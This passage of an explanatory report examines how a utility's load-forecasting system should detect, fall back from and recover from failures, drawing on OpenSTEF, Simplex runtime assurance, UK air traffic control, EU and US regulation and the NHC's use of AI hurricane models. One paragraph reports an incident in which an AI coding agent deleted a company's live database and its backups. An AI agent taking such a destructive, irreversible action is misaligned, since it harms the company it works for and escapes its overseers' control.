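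OpenSTEF's *Reliability and Fallback Strategies*, another version of the documentation, describes a fallback better suited to the utility. This fallback repeats last week's load, or the load from two weeks ago if last week's is missing. The software fills gaps in the main model's inputs in a similar way. It also retrains any model more than seven days old and can use the fallback if retraining hasn't succeeded. If a model's score drops too low, the recommended program starts retraining and reuses the last valid forecast in the meantime.

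All these layers exist because grid operators schedule power and bid in markets at fixed times, so a missing forecast is often worse than an imperfect one. OpenSTEF also advises marking fallback forecasts so that operators know to be careful. Neither document reports how large the fallbacks' errors are, so the utility would have to measure those errors in its own backtest.

### Correcting and retraining the model

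Suppose a data centre opens and adds 120 MW to the load at all hours. The forecasts for the first three days are too low by 118, 125 and 117 MW. From the fourth day, staff can correct the forecasts by recalibration, adding the average error of 120 MW to each one.

Retraining can be much slower. Suppose the model uses only weather and the calendar, and engineers refit it on the past 365 days. If the data centre was open for 30 of them, the new fit raises the forecast by roughly 120 × 30 / 365, or 10 MW, which leaves it 110 MW too low. The engineers would have to give recent days more weight or tell the model when the data centre opened. But if each degree of cold now adds 12 MW instead of 8, a constant correction can't help and retraining is the right remedy.

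Retraining doesn't have to change the whole model. In one case from the 2025 study of concept shift described earlier, correcting the model for six inputs was enough.

Retraining does harm if the new readings come from a frozen meter, as described earlier. OpenSTEF's guide gives the same warning but no measured loss of accuracy. Simple arithmetic shows how the damage could get past a common safeguard. Many organisations install a retrained model only if it beats the old one on recent data. Suppose engineers retrain the weather-and-calendar model on a month of loads that include the frozen north meter:

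| | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1,000 MW | 880 MW |
| Error against the meters' total of 880 MW | 120 MW | 0 MW |
| Error against the power stations' output of 1,000 MW | 0 MW | 120 MW |

Staff need to repair the recorded loads before they retrain, and compare the models on loads from a source they trust. A program that compared the models using the meter readings would install the wrong one.

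By default, OpenSTEF also penalizes the old model by a factor of 1.2, because a new model should stay accurate for longer. If the utility compared average errors this way, a new model with an error of 23 MW would replace an old one with an error of 20 MW. This is reasonable when demand is changing gradually, but it also makes it easier for a slightly corrupted model to replace the old one.

Returning to an earlier version is the quickest remedy for a bad update, provided a good version still exists. If the utility retrains weekly and keeps four versions, and a meter stays frozen for five weeks, every saved version will have been trained partly on false readings. The utility should keep one version trained on checked data where the retraining program can't overwrite it. Staff have to restore the old software along with the old model. If the software update supplies today's temperature in place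 of tomorrow's, an older model will receive the wrong temperature too.

### A simple system behind a complex one

Engineers who design aircraft and robots often want to use a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can prove safe. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains one solution using two sorting programs, a slow one that is proven correct and a fast one that is not. A small, proven checking program lets the fast one rearrange the list but not alter any item in it, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever bugs the fast program has.

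The Simplex architecture applies this idea to control systems. A monitor lets a complex controller run while that is safe and otherwise switches to a simple one. The monitor often can't determine whether a command is correct, so it checks whether the simple controller could recover after the command. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that its secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for over 25 years.

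Sha lists three conditions for the design to work. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part or the switch. The simple part must run in time. And it must work correctly despite the faults it is meant to handle.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, show why timing is difficult. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour hasn't crashed yet, but braking can't save it. If the car can brake at a rate a, it is safe at distance d and speed v only if

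v² ≤ 2ad

The utility has a similar problem with its scheduling deadline. If schedules close at noon and the switch to the fallback takes 30 minutes, an alarm at 11:45 is too late, even though no customer has lost power.

The main example is a system that prevents F-16 fighters from hitting the ground. In 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system predicted the collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The designers ranked preventing collisions third among the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off. So the designers measured how late pilots would pull up on their own, and set the system to act only after that point.

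The recovery system also must not act when its data are bad. If the navigation unit failed, the recovery could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. A forecasting system needs the same precaution, because switching to last week's load is harmful if last week's readings are wrong.

The design can't give the utility the guarantee it gives the sorting programs, because a program can check that a list is in order before anyone uses it, but nobody can check tomorrow's forecast until tomorrow. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the simple controller is safe, but the utility can't make such checks in time. The utility's fallback is also far from proven, since it fails on 20 days a year. The design does limit how long a broken model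 stays in use.

The system also needs a rule for switching back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup in the traditional design stays in control forever. Their version can return control to the main controller and retrain it. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between systems that switch back as soon as the danger has passed and "latched" systems, which wait for a separate release condition. Without a latch, a system near the limit can switch back and forth repeatedly. A latch suits the utility better, because a frozen meter that starts moving may freeze again an hour later.

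### When the backup has the same fault

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an incident in which an AI agent deleted a company's live database in nine seconds. The company couldn't recover the backups because the same credentials gave access to both the database and the backups. The account is self-reported, but any organisation can test for the same weakness by trying to delete a backup with the credentials its programs normally use and checking that the attempt fails.

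A backup on separate equipment can still fail along with the main system if both run the same software. On 28 August 2023 the system that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control received a plan it couldn't handle and shut itself down. The Stack reports that the backup had separate hardware, power and data feeds, but applied the same logic to the same flight plan and shut down too. Computer Weekly reports that, according to the final review, the main system had acted as programmed when it put itself into maintenance mode. Doing so withheld its output, which was safe only if another system could take over.

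Recovery then depended on people. The Independent reports that the engineer on duty was at home and took 90 minutes to reach work. BTW Media reports that the manual procedure could handle about 60 flight plans an hour, compared with the usual 700 to 800. Controllers kept aircraft safe by severely reducing traffic, and the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers.

Forecasting by hand is a more practical fallback for the utility, which needs one figure a day. An experienced operator can also adjust a forecast for record cold, when the model and last week's load are both poor guides. But a grid company with thousands of substations couldn't forecast them all by hand. It would have to decide in advance which substations matter most, or tell schedulers that it has no forecast and let them hold extra reserve.

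The utility's usual fallback copies last week's load as recorded by the same meters the main model uses. It works for the first week after the north meter freezes, but from the eighth day it copies the frozen readings and forecasts 880 MW. OpenSTEF's rule of going back two weeks doesn't help, because it applies when last week's readings are missing, and the frozen readings are present but false. A fallback based on the power stations' output wouldn't have this fault.

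Even a few shared faults can make a fallback much less effective. If the main model fails on six days a year and the fallback fails independently on 5.5% of days, both fail on about 0.3 days a year. If two of the six failures come from a meter that the fallback also uses, both fail on about 2.2 days a year.

### How much speed is worth

A forecaster with six failures a year is usable on 98.4% of days if each failure lasts one day, but on only 91.8% if each lasts five:

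Share of usable days = 1 − (failures per year × days each one lasts) / 365

A fallback can recover most of the difference. Suppose staff notice each five-day failure on the first evening and use the fallback for the other four days. They also sometimes switch to it when the main model would have been fine. The fallback fails on 5.5% of the days it runs.

| Situation | Bad days a year | Usable days |
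|---|---|---|
| Six one-day failures | 6 | 98.4% |
| Six five-day failures, no fallback | 30 | 91.8% |
| Six five-day failures, fallback from the second day | 7.3 | 98.0% |
| The same, plus 18 needless switches of one day each | 8.3 | 97.7% |
| The same, plus 18 needless switches of five days each | 12.2 | 96.6% |

Even with 18 needless five-day switches, the utility does much better than with no fallback. When faults last for days, it should therefore switch quickly, even if its detector is unreliable. But it should also end needless switches quickly, since letting each one last five days instead of one adds about four bad days a year.

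If failures last only one day, switching to the fallback after each one increases the number of bad days. Six one-day failures, each followed by five unnecessary days on the fallback, would give about 7.6 bad days instead of 6. These figures also depend on the fallback being as good during a failure as at other times, which won't be true at the start of a heat wave.

### Testing that the forecast has recovered

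Suppose a technician replaces the north meter, and the software shows the new one as online. The next forecast could still be bad for several reasons. The model may still be using last week's false readings as inputs. Engineers may have installed a model retrained on those readings. Or staff may have started adding 120 MW to each forecast while the meter was frozen, then forgotten to stop. With the meter working, the model forecasts about 1,000 MW again, and the correction raises that to 1,120 MW.

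*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends recording the diagnosis, the proposed change, the action taken and the verified recovery separately. Verifying recovery requires an acceptance criterion, a stated result that the repaired service must achieve. The utility could use two criteria, the first being that the repaired system forecasts close to 1,000 MW when the failed day is replayed through it. For the second, the utility could run the main model in a shadow run for five days while the fallback issues the official forecasts. Staff should compare the results with the power stations' output, in case the new meter is wrong too.

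Counting failures over five days is a weak test, because a system left with a 30 MW bias after the repair would still have none 42% of the time. The average error is more informative. If daily errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 MW, their five-day average has a standard deviation of 20 / √5, or about 9 MW. If the utility requires this average to be within 15 MW of zero, a system with a 30 MW bias will fail the test about 95% of the time, and a fully repaired one about 9% of the time. Using the fallback for five days would result in about 0.3 failures on average, compared with 0.8 for a model with a 30 MW bias.

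Staff can practise all this in drills before a real failure. Jarmak advises stating the goal of the recovery before causing the fault. The utility might write, "If the north meter freezes at 6 a.m., the system will issue a forecast by noon that is within 20 MW of the forecast from an undamaged copy." Comparing the two forecasts lets staff judge the result that day, without waiting for the actual load. They should time the recovery from the start of the fault to the first good forecast, since a program may restart in seconds but keep producing bad forecasts for hours.

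Jarmak also recommends a negative control, in which a system without the recovery measures takes the same test. If that system passes, the drill hasn't tested recovery. The people running the drill mustn't give staff information they wouldn't have in a real failure, such as which meter is frozen. One success isn't enough, because the same fault can have different effects. Jarmak cites experiments by Vogel and colleagues on three data-processing systems, in which the effect of a fault changed from one injection to the next.

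Grid operators already hold drills for the loss of a control centre. *Standard EOP-008-1*, from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, requires them to time the switch to backup every year and run the backup for at least two continuous hours. Two hours would be too short to reveal the weakness in the utility's fallback, which appears only on the eighth day that a meter is frozen. To find it, staff could replay ten days of data with the meter frozen and check every forecast.

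## What do regulators and forecasting services demand before they trust a system?

The utility can run all the tests described, but somebody still has to decide which results are good enough. European law and US banking guidance leave most of that decision to the organisation that supplies or uses the model. Hurricane forecasters have made that decision gradually, giving a new model more influence as its live record grew.

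### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets accuracy and monitoring duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity. These duties would apply to the utility's forecaster only if it counted as a safety component.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

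Article 15 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to declare its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Suppliers "may" achieve this with backup or fail-safe plans, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, so a fallback is optional. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy and robustness without clearly defining either term. A supplier could probably declare an average error of 2% for the utility's model without mentioning that it fails six times a year.

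Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later forecasts. Suppose a shop's model forecasts low umbrella sales, so the shop orders only ten and sells them all. If the model learns from that sales figure, it will forecast low sales again, however many customers left without an umbrella.

Article 72, reproduced in Springlex's *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems* (2024), requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to identify any need for immediate corrective action. It sets no limit on how long a failure may go unnoticed. The duty also falls on the provider, so if the utility had bought its model, the supplier would have to monitor it, but the utility would hold the load data that show whether the forecasts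 were right.

The original Act required the European Commission to issue a binding template for monitoring plans. The amended version, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls instead for guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first duties start.

Aviation has its own EU safety regulation, which the 2026 amendment also changes. The 2024 guidance on machine learning from the EU's aviation safety agency is a concept paper and is not legally binding.

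### US bank guidance

Banks use models to forecast losses, among other things. In April 2026 three US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using such models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is advice, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, but KPMG reports that the regulators plan to request information about both.

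According to the guidance, serious risk can remain even after rigorous validation. Banks should normally validate a model before first using it. If they can't wait, they should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. Once the model is in use, they should keep comparing its outputs with real outcomes and have procedures for responding to problems. Each bank sets its own thresholds for acceptable performance.

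The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get things changed. An analyst who finds a fault in the utility's model but can't delay its release would meet the first two conditions but not the third.

The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules from its definition of a model. Copying last week's load is a fixed rule, so a bank with a similar fallback could leave it out of its model checks, even though it would depend on that fallback whenever the main model failed.

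| What is required | EU AI Act, Articles 15 and 72 (binding, not yet in force) | US bank guidance (advice) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | An "appropriate" level, declared in the instructions | Results within thresholds the bank sets |
| Robustness | As much resilience to faults as possible | Tests of assumptions and data quality |
| Detection | Monitoring throughout the system's lifetime | Monitoring suited to the model's importance |
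| Diagnosis | Enough analysis to identify a need for corrective action | Identification of the model's errors and limitations |
| Recovery | Backup or fail-safe plans as an option | Procedures for responding, such as adjusting or rebuilding the model |
| Numerical pass mark | None | None |

Leaving out the numbers makes sense because a bakery and a power grid need very different levels of reliability. But customers then learn little from a statement that a system complies unless they can also see the pass marks its owner chose. Regulators can set numbers for narrower tasks. For example, the North American drill for losing a grid control centre, described earlier, requires at least two continuous hours on the backup every year.

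### AI at the US National Hurricane Center

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a five-day forecast for each storm every six hours. Its specialists compare many computer models before settling on an official forecast. Most of the older models solve physical equations, while the new AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather.

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett describes 2024 and 2025 as a period of learning about the AI models and building trust in them. The NHC and its partners tested the models before using them for any operational decisions. Dan Brown, the NHC's head of operations, says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that forecasters began using AI models in operations in late June 2025. He also says that in 2026 the NHC added Google DeepMind's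 model to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models' forecasts.

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared DeepMind's forecasts with the official ones for the 2025 season. Track error is the distance between a storm's forecast position and its actual one. These are the averages in nautical miles (one is about 1.15 ordinary miles):

| Days ahead | Atlantic, NHC | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, NHC | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
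|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's three-day forecasts in the Atlantic had an error 18% smaller than the NHC's. Cangialosi and colleagues call this advantage slight, and it was slight in terms of skill, which they measure as the percentage by which a forecast reduces the error of a simple baseline. The baseline uses only the storm's recent movement and the usual behaviour of past storms. DeepMind's skill was 77% and the NHC's was 72%.

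DeepMind's lead continued in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports preliminary figures to early September in which DeepMind's track errors were up to 30% smaller than the NHC's at five days. Three days before Hurricane Isaias hit Florida in October, DeepMind predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while two leading physics-based systems predicted it at least a day too late. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) takes this comparison from an analysis by HurriLab, a company Hogsett founded after leading the NHC's adoption of AI models.

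These forecasts are strong evidence of accuracy, and better than any backtest. DeepMind made them before anyone knew the outcomes, so leakage can't explain the results. But the 103 forecasts in the three-day Atlantic comparison for 2025 aren't all independent. They come from about a dozen storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to share their errors.

Accuracy on hurricane tracks also doesn't carry over to other tasks. DeepMind's forecasts of wind speed three days ahead in the eastern Pacific were off by 12.9 knots on average, compared with 10.5 for the NHC. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European weather centre's AI model beat the centre's physics-based model on tracks in 2025 but showed no skill on intensity. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third in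 backtests on the 2025 season. Lowry is rightly cautious about whether the improvement will hold in live forecasts.

An accurate model is also no help if its forecast arrives late. Cangialosi and colleagues note that some AI models weren't consistently available on time in 2025. They compared only models available at least two-thirds of the time. DeepMind's model wasn't running for the first two Atlantic storms or the first five in the eastern Pacific, so the comparison leaves those storms out.

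### Forecasts that jump around

Brown warns that individual models can "wildly flip their tracks or intensity projections from cycle to cycle". Average error doesn't measure these swings. Suppose one model's successive forecasts put landfall 50 miles north of the true point, then 50 miles south, then 50 miles north again, while another model puts it 60 miles north every time. The first has the smaller average error, but its forecast moves by 100 miles every six hours, and officials who followed it might evacuate the wrong town and then have to evacuate another.

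Cangialosi and colleagues therefore measure consistency separately. From 2023 to 2025, official four- and five-day Atlantic track forecasts were about as accurate as one of the main consensus aids, and changed less from one forecast to the next. Lowry explains that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in 2026, DeepMind's forecasts at first shifted far more than the NHC's, although its track errors were the lowest of any model's. The utility faces the same trade-off when starting and stopping a generator costs money.

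Blending models reduces the jumps. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* lists DeepMind's model as one of six in a track consensus, which is a simple average of their forecasts. When all six are available, a sudden 120-mile shift in DeepMind's forecast moves the average by only 20 miles. Averaging also reduces the influence of DeepMind's forecast when it is right. The 2025 version of this consensus, which did not include DeepMind's model, had an average Atlantic error of 98.8 nautical miles at three days, compared with 66.5 for DeepMind's.

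In 2025, DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than the NHC's at most lead times in both oceans, which doesn't support Hogsett's claim that the official forecast is more skillful than any individual model. A better reason to keep specialists is what they do when a model is wrong. Brown points out that they study live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. They can also compare DeepMind with models that make different kinds of mistakes, and rely on those instead. DeepMind is part of the process because it is accurate, but much of the ability to detect and recover from its errors comes from the specialists and the other models.

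### A pass mark for average error

The NHC has numerical targets under a US law on government performance. Its 2025 target for average Atlantic track error two days ahead was at most 52 nautical miles, which it narrowly missed with 53.4 over the season. It missed the intensity target by more, with an average error of 13.7 knots against a goal of 10.

But intensity was hard to forecast in 2025, because an unusually large share of forecasts involved rapidly strengthening storms. The simple baseline's error was also 40% above its average for the previous five years. The NHC's skill relative to that baseline rose slightly, from 39.4% to 40.7%. Under a target for raw error, a service can therefore fail even though it has improved, or pass because it had an easy year. The utility can account for this by comparing its model with the fallback on the same days. It should still count failures, because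 customers lose power whether or not the day was hard to forecast.

### Backtest, shadow run, limited use, full use

Staged release turns the same gradual approach into a procedure. In slides from 2005, NOAA, the US agency that includes the NHC, already separated scientific validation of space-weather models from operational validation, which uses only the data available in real time. It also listed a third kind of evidence, a model's recent performance under current conditions. The utility did only scientific validation before it approved its forecaster.

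Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Phorecaster 365*, propose a more detailed version for forecasting sales of medicines. A system would go through tests on artificial data, a replay of past forecasts, a shadow run, a small pilot with planners, and then full use. A failed check can send it back a stage, and a serious incident can suspend its forecasts. Here is how the utility might adapt the scheme, with the first two stages combined:

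| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Grounds for going back |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest | The model beats the fallback on readings as they first arrived, and the system handles planted faults | Somebody finds later information in the inputs |
| Shadow run | The live system issues every forecast on time, with errors like those in the backtest | Missing forecasts, or clearly larger errors |
| Limited use | Staff make better decisions with the forecasts and reject bad ones | Two failures within 90 days, or staff acting on a forecast marked unreliable |
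| Full use | Monitoring and drills keep meeting their pass marks | A failure nobody can explain, or a major change to the data or software |

For the replay, Kazemzadeh and Naderi record both when an event happened and when the forecaster could have known about it. If a company corrects a March invoice in May, a replay of an April forecast has to use the uncorrected figure. This rule would have stopped the utility from backtesting on repaired sensor readings, because engineers made the repairs months later.

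Kazemzadeh and Naderi found similar faults in their own early experiments. One input included sales from the day being forecast, and they had trained some models on the whole series before the final test. One version trained on the whole series had a typical error of 6.9 units, while comparable versions had errors of about 10. They don't count any of these figures as evidence of accuracy.

The proposal has had little testing. The prototype ran on one year of artificial sales data with no missing readings and no days without sales. Nobody has yet tried the replay on real company records, the shadow run, the pilot or full use. Both researchers disclose that they work for companies that could sell the system. The scheme is useful as a checklist, but no results show that it prevents failures.

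A shadow run tests the live data feed without putting customers at risk, but it can't show that failures are rare. A system that fails six times a year has a 22% chance of getting through a 90-day run without a failure. A shadow run also can't show how staff will use the forecasts, because nobody acts on them.

Limited use shows how staff behave while limiting the harm from mistakes. During this stage, the utility could hold a reserve of 120 MW instead of 50 MW, enough to cover its usual 100 MW failures, and reduce the extra reserve as the live record improves. Or it could average the new forecast with the old one, so that a 100 MW error becomes 50 MW when the old forecast is right. The NHC similarly uses its record to size the cone it draws around a storm's forecast track, so that two-thirds of its official errors over the past five years would fall inside. For 2026, it shrank the two-day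 Atlantic circle by 8% because its recent forecasts were more accurate.

The utility should write down the grounds for going back before the stage starts, when nobody has a reason to excuse a failure. With the rule of two failures in 90 days, a system that fails six times a year has a 44% chance of going back in any 90-day period. For one that fails once a year, the chance is about 3%. (These figures assume that failures are independent.)

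### An evidence file for the utility

Kazemzadeh and Naderi list the evidence that should accompany a release, including the intended use, the test results, the recovery procedures, and a named owner for each remaining weakness. The decision can be to approve, restrict, hold back or reject the system, and it comes with a review date. The utility could fit its version of this record on one page.

Each day by noon, the system issues one forecast of the next day's load. An error above 50 MW counts as a failure. The certification is valid for the current software and data suppliers, on days when the temperature is within the range of the training data.

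| Claim | Test | Pass mark | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is better than last week's load | Backtest on raw readings, using 20 days on which exactly one of the two fails | The model is the better one on at least 15 | An analyst who didn't build the model |
| The live system works like the tested one | 90-day shadow run | All 90 forecasts arrive by noon, and replays reproduce them | Control-room manager |
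| It fails on fewer than 12 days a year | One year of limited use | No more than 6 failures | Reserve manager |
| The monitor catches at least 90% of sensor faults in time | 29 planted faults | All 29 caught | Outside engineer |
| False alarms occur on fewer than 5% of ordinary days | 300 unaltered days | No more than 8 false alarms | Outside engineer |
| Staff choose the right remedy at least 70% of the time | 20 drills with hidden causes, five each of four kinds | At least 18 right | Outside engineer |
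| The right remedy works at least 80% of the time | 14 drills | All 14 give a forecast by noon within 20 MW of an undamaged copy's | Control-room manager |
| The fallback survives a long meter fault | Replay of ten days with the north meter frozen | Within 20 MW of an undamaged copy's fallback every day | An analyst who didn't build the model |

The pass marks for rates give at least 95% confidence in each claim if the trials are independent and resemble real conditions. However, a system that meets the required rate can still miss the pass mark. For example, a forecaster with a long-run average of six failures a year has only about a 61% chance of having six or fewer in a given year.

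If detection, diagnosis and recovery barely meet their claims, coverage is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%, so about three of six failures a year still do harm. Three separate results, each at 95% confidence, guarantee only about 85% confidence in that combined figure. Passing the five complete drills described earlier would show coverage above 50% with less testing. But if one of the five failed, the utility would have too few drills to tell how reliable each stage was.

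The utility's current system would fail at least the last row, because its fallback goes wrong from the eighth day that a meter is frozen. The utility could limit each use of the fallback to a week until engineers connect the system to the power stations' output. Record heat and cold would stay on the list of weaknesses, because they fall outside the conditions in the file. The reserve manager would be responsible for that entry and hold 120 MW of reserve whenever the weather forecast goes beyond the training data.
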